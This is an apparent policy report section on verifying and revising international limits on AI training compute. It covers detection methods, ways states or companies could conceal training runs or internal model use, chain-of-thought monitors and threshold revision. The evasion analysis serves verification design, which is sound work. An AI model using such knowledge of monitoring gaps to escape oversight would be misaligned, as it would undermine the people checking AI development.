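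Even a publicly known site's size is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a site estimated at 382 MW, the range is 273 to 535 MW. TechSpot reports that estimates based on cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Epoch AI also revises its figures as it learns more. It lowered its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

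Outsiders also have to guess how long a run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. Suppose they know that a site has exactly 300,000 H100s, but know only that it trained one model for 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50 percent of full speed. The total compute could be from 0.5 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With this kind of evidence, outsiders could detect a run at ten times the limit, but they could not tell whether a run at 1.2 times the limit had exceeded it.

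#### Electricity

Electricity records are more informative than pictures because they show how much power a site used. AI training tends to draw a high, steady load for weeks, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But bitcoin mines and large refrigerated warehouses also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, more than twenty times what the training run at the limit would need.

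*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 technical methods, found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Without that error rate, an international body could not say how much weight to give an unusual power reading.

Other governments can photograph a site from space without permission, but they need the electricity company's cooperation to get its meter readings. A government can more easily monitor sites in its own country. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) proposes that Congress require American data centres to report their electricity use, with separate figures for training and for running finished models. The American government could use these figures to check companies' notices, but China would still have to decide whether to believe the figures.

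### Evidence that needs cooperation

#### Cloud records

Companies that rent out computing already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, how the chips are connected, and how long they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of these records as currently deployable. But the records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and a single provider cannot see all of a run that a customer splits across several providers.

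The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, describes a way to connect these records to notices. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would check for this notice before granting access to a large number of chips. The board considers this technically feasible.

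The arrangement would suit a notify-and-justify scheme if the provider checked only that a notice existed and no official could refuse one. The board says its approach could also support a licensing system, so a government that opposed licences would want the treaty to exclude that use.

Software can also examine the pattern of power, network traffic and chip activity to judge whether a customer is training a model. In one set of tests, such programs recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but when training is rare, even that accuracy can produce many false alerts. A provider might run 1,000 large jobs in a month, 50 of them training. A program that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job would flag about 48 of the training jobs and about 48 of the others, so half its alerts would be false. The tests also took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically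 tested the programs against customers who try to disguise their work.

#### Checks inside the data centre

Inspectors could already visit a declared site, count the chips and ask to see records, but they cannot be at every site all the time. Equipment installed at the sites could keep records between visits.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a cluster did only the work its operator declared. A device records a digital fingerprint, or hash, of all data that enters or leaves the cluster, along with the time. If anyone later altered the data, it would no longer match the hash. When an inspector asks, the operator has to show that the declared work would have produced the recorded traffic. If the operator can show this, the inspector has good evidence that the cluster did no undeclared work. The method applies only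 to clusters that the inspector knows about, and the paper leaves the search for hidden ones to other work.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded question from a server. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could help a government discover that chips had left the country, though it would not reveal what they were computing.

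The most direct evidence would come from a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records how many operations it performs. The H100 already has operation counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and a chip's owner could interfere with them. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. If work began now, most frontier chips might have one between 2032 and 2034.

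Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. The UN advisers report that some think it could be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its proposed system includes new verification hardware with a narrow purpose, which may be easier to trust than a complex AI chip.

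Part of the disagreement is about how secure the equipment has to be. A state with an advanced laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands one at a time would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the equipment does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves traces inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. However, a hidden flaw added at the factory could affect every chip, and inspectors would be much less likely to notice it.

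The table gives that paper's ratings for the main technical methods. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Evidence | Readiness | Who would have to cooperate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Currently deployable | Cloud companies | Chips that developers own |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Electricity companies, for meter readings | The purpose of the computing |
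| Site inspection | Currently deployable | Host government | Undeclared sites |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Chipmakers and owners | Older chips that nobody registers |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Chip owners | What the chips are doing |
| Compute counters in chips | Requires research and development | Chipmakers and owners | Chips without a counter |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires research and development | Developers | Undeclared runs |

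The methods that are ready now mostly help a government supervise its own companies. The same paper rates cloud records as a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for an international treaty. A reporting scheme could begin with these methods, but other governments would at first have to trust much of what the home government reported.

### What compute totals miss

Even an exact count of training compute would not reliably indicate what a model can do. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nonetheless the more capable model. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from making the first stage of training larger. A compute limit set between the two totals would have applied only to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

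Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, in which the model generates text or code as it does for a customer, so from outside the training can look like ordinary use. Traditional training is easier to recognise because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Methods that need less communication between chips are improving, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs.

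A developer can also improve a finished model with relatively little compute. Further training on specialised data typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, that would be less than 10²⁵ FLOP, or under a month's work for 10,000 H100s. Such a project could add a dangerous ability without leaving any sign visible to satellites.

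Some gains in capability require no further training. A model may solve harder problems if it has more time to reason or can try several answers and choose the best. The extra computing happens while someone is using the model, so the training total stays the same.

More efficient training also makes detection harder because it can force the body to lower the limit. As the earlier table shows, a lower limit covers smaller sites, which outsiders are least able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an enforcement system. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they already know about, but this would cost more as the number of sites grew.

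### Public release and internal use

A public release is easy to observe. Anyone can note the date and try the model, and if the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. If the guidance advised against releasing a certain kind of model before March, a release in January would be obvious.

Limits on who may use a model are harder to check. In the earlier example, guidance reserves a new model for vetted security teams for six months. If a company opened the model to everyone, the press would soon report it, but a sale of access to one unvetted customer might never become public. A government agency could also receive a version with weaker safeguards under a secret contract, and outside testers with ordinary accounts would not see that version.

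Internal use leaves even less evidence. In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 AI agents on its own research, and each produces 50 pieces of text, or tokens, per second. The model uses 10¹² parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, each parameter requires two operations, so the agents need

10,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹² = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

If an H100 achieves a tenth of its maximum speed at this work, the company needs about 10,000 of them, or 3 percent of a site with 300,000. An outside estimate of the site's power could be wrong by more than ten times the power those chips use. Even readings from the site's electricity meter would not reveal the agents, because they would do the same kind of computing as models that serve customers.

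#### Outside testers

Outside testers can show that a model did something dangerous under stated conditions, but if they fail to make it do something, that doesn't prove it is unable to. The UN advisers also warn that methods for examining the inner workings of frontier models are not yet reliable enough to verify those models for others.

Testers may not know whether they have the model that the company uses internally. The company could give them a hash of the model's weights, a code that would change if the weights did. An inspector with access to the company's systems could later compare it with the hash of the model in use. This would show whether the two models were the same, but not what the company's engineers were using the internal one for.

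Some recent chips also let a tester and a developer run an agreed test without showing the developer the questions or the tester the model's weights, so that each learns only the result. This could ease a government's worry that foreign testers would steal a model. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current versions do not support work that runs on several chips at once, as frontier models do. The UN advisers add that the technique is probably not secure against every state.

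#### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators working inside the company could see much more. With the access that Amodei proposes, they could audit records and ask engineers whether an unreleased model was writing code for its successor. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question employees. It argues that these inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

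That is plausible for projects at the places where the inspectors work. They would know less about a separate military site or a project that managers kept from most employees. A few inspectors could not read everything that thousands of agents produced, so they would have to rely on samples and automated searches, which would depend on the company's records being complete.

Whether other governments can learn of a departure depends largely on whom the evaluators may tell, as with the auditor under the White House accord. If evaluators report to the home government, that government can file an accurate notice or keep quiet. Other governments would gain an independent source only if evaluators could tell the international body directly that a notice was missing. The company could still protect its trade secrets, because the evaluators would not have to explain how the model worked.

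#### Whistleblowers

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and the UN advisers treat this protection as one of four main means of verification.

An unreported departure is harder to keep secret when more people know of it. If 300 employees know and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. With 30 employees, it is about 14 percent. Real employees do not decide independently, since the same loyalty or fear of prosecution may keep all of them silent. The number who know depends on the project. Thousands of people might use an internal coding model, while a secret defence project might involve only a few dozen.

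Whistleblower protection would probably work better in some countries than in others. An American engineer could approach a journalist or a member of Congress, though doing so might end their career, while a Chinese engineer would have fewer safe options. A register that relied mainly on whistleblowers could therefore be as skewed towards American departures as one built on official reports.

### Acting on reports from third parties

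An international body needs a procedure for handling information that doesn't come from the government concerned. Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations provide one for disease outbreaks.

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, which could include doctors, news media or other governments. WHO must assess such a report, pass the information to the state where the event is allegedly happening, and ask that state for verification before acting on the report. It can keep its source confidential only for a good reason. States that find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller who has crossed a border, should tell WHO within 24 hours if practicable.

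Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to provide the information it has. If the event could become an international emergency, WHO offers to help assess it. The state may refuse, but WHO can then share what it knows with other states if the risk is serious enough.

WHO used this procedure at the start of the covid-19 pandemic. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan that it had found in public sources the day before. China provided information on 3 January, about a day later than Article 10 requires. WHO did not have to wait for China to notify it, but it still depended on China for most of the facts.

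An AI body could use similar steps. Suppose an analyst reports that a site in Country D has run near full power for three months and that its owner has announced no large model. The body's technical staff would check the estimate and privately ask Country D whether any project there had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP. Country D would have to acknowledge the question within a day. It would have two weeks to answer, because adding up the compute could take longer than confirming a cluster of illnesses. If it did not answer, the body could publish the evidence with its margin of error and record that Country D had not replied.

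Asking privately before publishing matters because some reports will be wrong. If outsiders watched 50 large sites, and each site had a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly appearing to host an unreported run, they would raise one false alarm a year on average. A body that published every suspicion would soon lose the trust of the governments it depended on. Competitors might also file false reports to force a company to disclose its plans.

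The body should treat sources differently from the way the health rules do. It could publish satellite evidence so that other governments could check it, but an employee who provides information would need confidentiality from the start. Intelligence from a rival government is harder to use, because the rival may refuse to show how it obtained the information. The body could use that intelligence to decide what to ask, but would need other evidence before publishing a finding.

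The treaty would have to permit the body to do all this. Otherwise, a government could argue that the body may consider only official notices, which would keep unreported departures off the register. Under a soft duty, a summit declaration could include the same procedure.

### Where discovery is likely

For a large training run, the probability of discovery, *p*, is the chance that outsiders know about the site multiplied by the chance that they recognise what happened there. If these chances are 95 percent and 50 percent, *p* is about 0.48. For internal use of an unreleased model, outsiders might have a 90 percent chance of learning that the model exists but only a 10 percent chance of learning that engineers used it too early, which would make *p* 0.09.

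In the earlier model, a government that loses 2 by reporting and 10 by being caught prefers to report if *p*, the chance of being caught, is at least 0.2. On these invented figures, it would report the training run and hide the internal use. Reporting a run can be worthwhile even if outsiders are not certain to detect it. But their chance of detecting internal use could still be far too low to make reporting it worthwhile, even if they knew exactly which companies had the most advanced models.

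Discovery also has to come early enough for its purpose. A government may still decide to report a training run because it expects others to discover it a year later, when the company releases the model. But a discovery that late would be useless as a warning, because the company could already have used the model to build the next one.

For observers who rely on public sources, *p* is probably higher for runs in the United States than in China. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are American, even though it includes smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage. American intelligence agencies may know much more about Chinese sites than the public does, but smaller governments could not rely on having access to that intelligence. They would benefit most from a body with its own technical staff.

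Several weak sources can together make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an unreported internal use has a 10 percent chance of discovery from outside, a 30 percent chance through an embedded evaluator and a 20 percent chance through a whistleblower. If these chances are independent, the combined probability is

1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.496.

That would be enough to change the government's choice in the example. The benefit would be smaller if one powerful manager could mislead the evaluator and silence the employees.

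The UN advisers describe a trade-off between transparency and security in closer monitoring, since even a site's location or capacity can reveal something of strategic value. To ease this trade-off, they suggest that rival states build and guard data centres together, where they could run sensitive checks without exposing everything else. Such sites could help with testing models, but they would not show what a company was doing elsewhere.

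Support for better tools has grown within the industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress says more than 1,300 employees backed the appeal, and recommends that national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. They could begin with tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors, which the UN advisers say operators could add to existing hardware. These would not show exactly what a model was computing, but they could be in use years before most chips had a secure counter.

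## How the guidance would be revised

A compute limit written as a fixed number goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take

10²⁷ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP

after *t* years. At *g* = 3, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, and at *g* = 6 it is 2.8 × 10²⁵. In the second case, a developer could build the kind of model that the guidance was meant to delay with less than 3 percent of the compute, and no government would owe anyone a report.

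### How fast efficiency improves

The table applies the formula to a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. It gives the limit that would be equally strict after one year and after two years, and how long the equivalent limit takes to halve and to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| *g* | After one year | After two years | Time to halve | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 months | 6.6 years |
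| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

The last column matters for detection because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

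Nobody knows *g* well. Several older estimates are close to 3. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *g* about 2.7. The 95 percent confidence interval for that halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a *g* of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

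Some newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests into one capability score for each model, and assumed that the score *C* depends on training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* reflects the quality of algorithms and data. The researchers measured *k* within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in each family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

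That result depends heavily on which model family *k* is taken from. LLaMA 2 alone gives a *g* of 4, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. At the central estimate, better methods would add about 0.3 points to the capability score each year with compute held constant. If the limit went unrevised for two years, developers who never exceeded it would still gain capability roughly equal to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

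In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts *g* at about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. Companies seldom publish their training compute, tests become too easy within a year or two, and existing estimates do not fully capture improvements made after the first stage of training.

The highest of these figures, about 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. Followers have an easier job than pioneers because they know the goal is achievable and may be able to learn from the leader's methods and outputs. A body trying to stop a known dangerous capability from spreading should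 therefore pay more attention to this kind of estimate than to estimates of progress at the frontier.

Even a good historical average might not apply to runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main improvements in language models save more compute in larger runs. It attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. If much of the progress came from scaling up a few such ideas, a limit that stopped runs from growing might also slow the efficiency gains that undermine the limit. But the paper extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and Ho thinks better training data also explains a large part of the progress.

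### Whether the number should fall or rise

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute limit, but there are also reasons to raise one. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), points out that society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous, and that regulators have the staff to assess only a limited number of models. They would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Because the compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, that threshold would usually have to rise.

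The two purposes soon lead to very different numbers. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold that rose fivefold a year with the largest training runs would reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ after two years. A limit that fell sixfold a year as efficiency improved (*g* = 6) would by then be 2.8 × 10²⁵, about 900 times lower. If the body had not stated the purpose of its limit, governments could defend almost any number in between.

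The advised limit on training runs has to depend on how dangerous they are. If it rose whenever companies planned larger runs, it would restrain nobody. The threshold for registering runs can rise with the size of the largest runs, but not for long if the advised limit is falling. In the earlier example, governments register runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the body advises against runs above 10²⁷. If the threshold rose fivefold a year and the limit fell sixfold, they would meet after eight months, and some runs above the limit would then go unregistered. The body would do better to keep the threshold at a tenth of the limit and hire more staff to read the additional notices.

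Lowering a limit would also put many finished models above it, and Erben and colleagues warn that regulators could end up examining systems far behind the frontier. A lower limit should therefore apply only to training that starts after a stated date.

### Revision in aviation, health and ozone law

ICAO revises a Standard by a Council vote, after which member states can object. Specialists draft the change and governments comment on it, then two-thirds of the Council, or 24 of its 36 members, must vote to adopt it. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the change takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. Blocking a change therefore takes 97 of 193 governments, and those that don't respond are in effect counted as accepting it. A government that dislikes the result can still file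 a difference. ICAO puts the average time from first proposal to adoption at about two years.

WHO's temporary recommendations are much faster, because no government votes on them. They expire after three months, which forces a review, but renewal can become routine. WHO declared polio an international emergency in May 2014 and was still extending its polio recommendations in 2025. Under the health regulations, they should have ended by the second annual assembly after the declaration.

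Changing the health regulations themselves takes longer. The World Health Assembly adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024. States had ten months from WHO's formal notice to reject them, and the amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not. The United States rejected them in July 2025, objecting that they would give WHO too much influence over American health policy, although the amended text calls WHO's recommendations non-binding. An AI body should not assume that governments will accept a revision just because its guidance is advisory.

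Opting out also leaves governments under different versions of the same rules, which is manageable for health procedures. With compute limits, however, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could exceed the limit in one country but not in another, and outsiders would need to know which version each government had accepted. Governments can depart from an advisory limit anyway, so the treaty could let them opt out of changes to the reporting duty but not of changes to the limit itself.

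The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has separate procedures for small and large changes. Governments can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which needs no ratification. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. The proposal must circulate at least six months before the meeting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

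Scientific panels review the ozone controls at least every four years, and governments have repeatedly used the results to tighten the controls. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. An AI treaty could borrow the protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments, with a quick procedure for changing a compute limit and a slower one for adding a new kind of limit, such as one on internal deployment.

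The next table shows how far a compute limit would drift during each procedure. A drift of 9 means developers could achieve the same capability with a ninth of the compute. The comparison is rough because the times are not all measured from the same stage.

| Procedure | Time | Drift at *g* = 3 | Drift at *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of a WHO temporary recommendation | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
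| Montreal Protocol adjustment, from proposal to effect | At least 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| 2024 health amendments, from adoption to effect | About 16 months | 4 | 10 |
| ICAO Standard, from first proposal to adoption | About 24 months | 9 | 36 |

### The EU's compute threshold and code of practice

The EU has a quick legal procedure for changing its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but has been slow to use it. The European Commission's *Article 51* states that the Commission "shall" amend the AI Act's thresholds as technology evolves. It does this through a delegated act, which lets it change certain details of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

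In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the EU's regulatory threshold for AI models, which dates from 2023, among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and several EU governments had asked it to, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

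In the EU, the pressure was to raise the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP because the existing threshold would cover too many older models. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security had assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising it, giving companies a quick way to contest their classification, or using measures other than compute.

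The drafters also wanted the Commission to review the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the compute threshold twice a year. A long interval suits a code about how companies organise their safety work, because they need time to build the procedures, but it would be a poor fit for a compute limit, which at *g* = 6 would drift by a factor of 36 in two years.

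Frequent changes are hard on companies too. A training run typically takes two to six months, so a limit that changes twice a year may change during a run. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect the next threshold to fall. The forecasts would not be binding, but they would give companies time to adjust their plans.

### What the body can learn from departures

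Each departure report provides some evidence about whether the limit is right. If governments with different interests all report runs slightly above it, give similar reasons and later publish reassuring test results, the limit may be too low. If one government reports a run at ten times the limit and says that its company needs to stay ahead, other governments learn something about that company but very little about the limit.

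A hypothetical example shows why the number of independent cases matters. The body's staff think the limit is equally likely to be sound or too strict. They expect a model trained above the limit to pass outside safety tests 90 percent of the time if the limit is too strict, and 60 percent of the time if it is sound. After one pass, the probability that the limit is too strict rises from 50 to 60 percent. After six independent passes it is 92 percent, but after five passes and one failure it is about 65 percent. Six models from the same company, tested by the same people, would be much weaker evidence than six independent cases, because one mistake could affect them all.

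Rare disasters are harder to learn about in this way. Even if each run carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, 20 runs in a row would pass without one about 12 percent of the time. A record without incidents can therefore support raising a limit that guards against frequent, moderate harm, but it is much weaker evidence for raising one meant to prevent loss of control. For that, the body would need evidence on how the models behave and whether people can still monitor them.

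The reports would also help estimate *g*. Ho explains that researchers need to know each model's training compute, capabilities and release date. A departure report with a final compute count and test results would supply the first two, which companies often keep to themselves. But these reports would cover only runs above the limit, and efficiency gains show up when smaller runs match larger ones. The body would learn more if it also asked for test results on the registered runs below the limit.

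Revision based on departures can go wrong if governments raise the limit after each one until it matches whatever the leading company has already done, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it accepted the American agreement with India. Fewer departures would then make the scheme appear to be working better. To guard against this, the body could require evidence from more than one government before raising a limit, along with test results from at least two developers, checked by people outside the developers' countries.

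The opposite danger is that the body lowers the limit because of a frightening forecast or a single bad incident. Companies that have already trained a powerful model might welcome this, since a lower limit would mostly inconvenience their competitors. Erben and colleagues warn that laboratories could also time their disclosures to move a threshold in their favour. For example, a leading company might publish an alarming test result shortly before a review and hold back a reassuring one.

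Efficiency gains would allow more capable systems under the same limit, so the guidance would loosen if the body waited for certainty before lowering the limit. It could instead lower the limit for six months on weaker evidence, then restore the old limit unless new results supported the change. Setting the limit too low does less harm when it is advisory, but if every ordinary project exceeded it, officials would soon start filing standard explanations, as many companies do under corporate governance codes.

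### Limits on compute, capability and time

How often the body has to revise a limit depends on what the limit measures.

| Kind of limit | Example | What forces a revision | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No run above 10²⁷ FLOP | More efficient training; better use of finished models | Every 4 to 8 months, if *g* is between 3 and 6 and the body tolerates a drift of 2 |
| Capability | No release of a model that can break into networks unaided | Tests that become too easy; better defences | When a test or a defence changes |
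| Time | 90 days before a new model may work on its successor | A change in the pace of development | Seldom, though the trigger may need updating |

A limit on training compute can become outdated even if training methods don't improve, because people can find better ways to use finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a limit on the compute used to run a model would also become outdated, because running models is becoming more efficient too.

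A capability limit avoids most of this drift. A model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether its training took 10²⁷ or 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit's wording can stay the same for years while the tests used to apply it change often, so the body would need authority to replace a test without revising the limit itself. But such a limit applies only once there is a model to test.

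*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would keep a compute threshold as the trigger, because tests cannot account for every danger, but would use test results to adjust it. When a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best, regulators would lower the threshold. For example, if a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP matched the dangerous abilities of one trained with 10²⁷, the body would have grounds to reduce the threshold by 60 percent without first settling the value of *g*.

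Waiting periods, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, depend even less on efficiency, but their effect still changes with the pace of development. If automated research doubled that pace, competitors who did not wait would make twice as much progress in 90 days, so a company that waited would fall further behind. Outside experts would have the same 90 days to examine a model that might be further ahead of the previous one. The body would also have to keep updating what counts as a new model, because a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

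### OpenAI's "evolving limits"

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote on X that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures rises and human capabilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

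Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for basing limits on perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and OpenAI reports its logarithm. If it uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

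GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

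This differs from how aviation and health law revise limits. An expiry date forces a review after a set time, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Under Pachocki's proposal, the limit stays in place until safety research catches up. That guards against lifting it out of impatience, but developers would be eager to declare the milestone met. Under a notify-and-justify rule, a government that let a company past the limit early would have to explain what had replaced the missing monitor.

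Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity:

- Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a small improvement may bring a larger leap in intelligence.

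His third caveat is probably the most serious for a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the company's progress between them came from reasoning and other later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. The fourth caveat means that the body would have to shrink the steps between successive limits as scores approached an unknown floor.

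The problem of comparison may be easier to solve. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819. This score can be compared with OpenAI's because both companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. For models that divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token, and using a different test set. OpenAI's main test set comes from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

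The proposal is still far from a working rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded a limit, and gives governments no specific role. Governments could fill some of these gaps by adopting the limits as guidance and reporting departures from them. Amodei, who wants the limits in law, has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

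### Who decides, and what applies in the meantime

Experts can estimate how much compute a dangerous capability takes, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable. Governments could state the purpose of each limit and the range it may move within, and a technical panel could set the number inside that range every six months. A change outside the range would need a vote. The panel would publish its reasons, and governments would have to publish theirs if they overruled it.

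The Montreal Protocol's double majority could be a useful model for the vote. A change might need the support of most governments that host frontier developers and most of those that don't. With only the United States and China in the first group, each would have a veto. If the body instead followed ICAO and let a change stand unless a majority objected, it could move faster, but the two countries might then depart from limits they had never supported. They would at least have to explain their objections in their reports.

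The panel also needs evidence that doesn't come only from the companies it affects. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But the experts' independence is of limited use if developers own all the measurements. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of regulators paying for their own ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without one improvement to see how much it contributed. These experiments are prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, so a public panel would have to run them on smaller models, and the results might not carry over.

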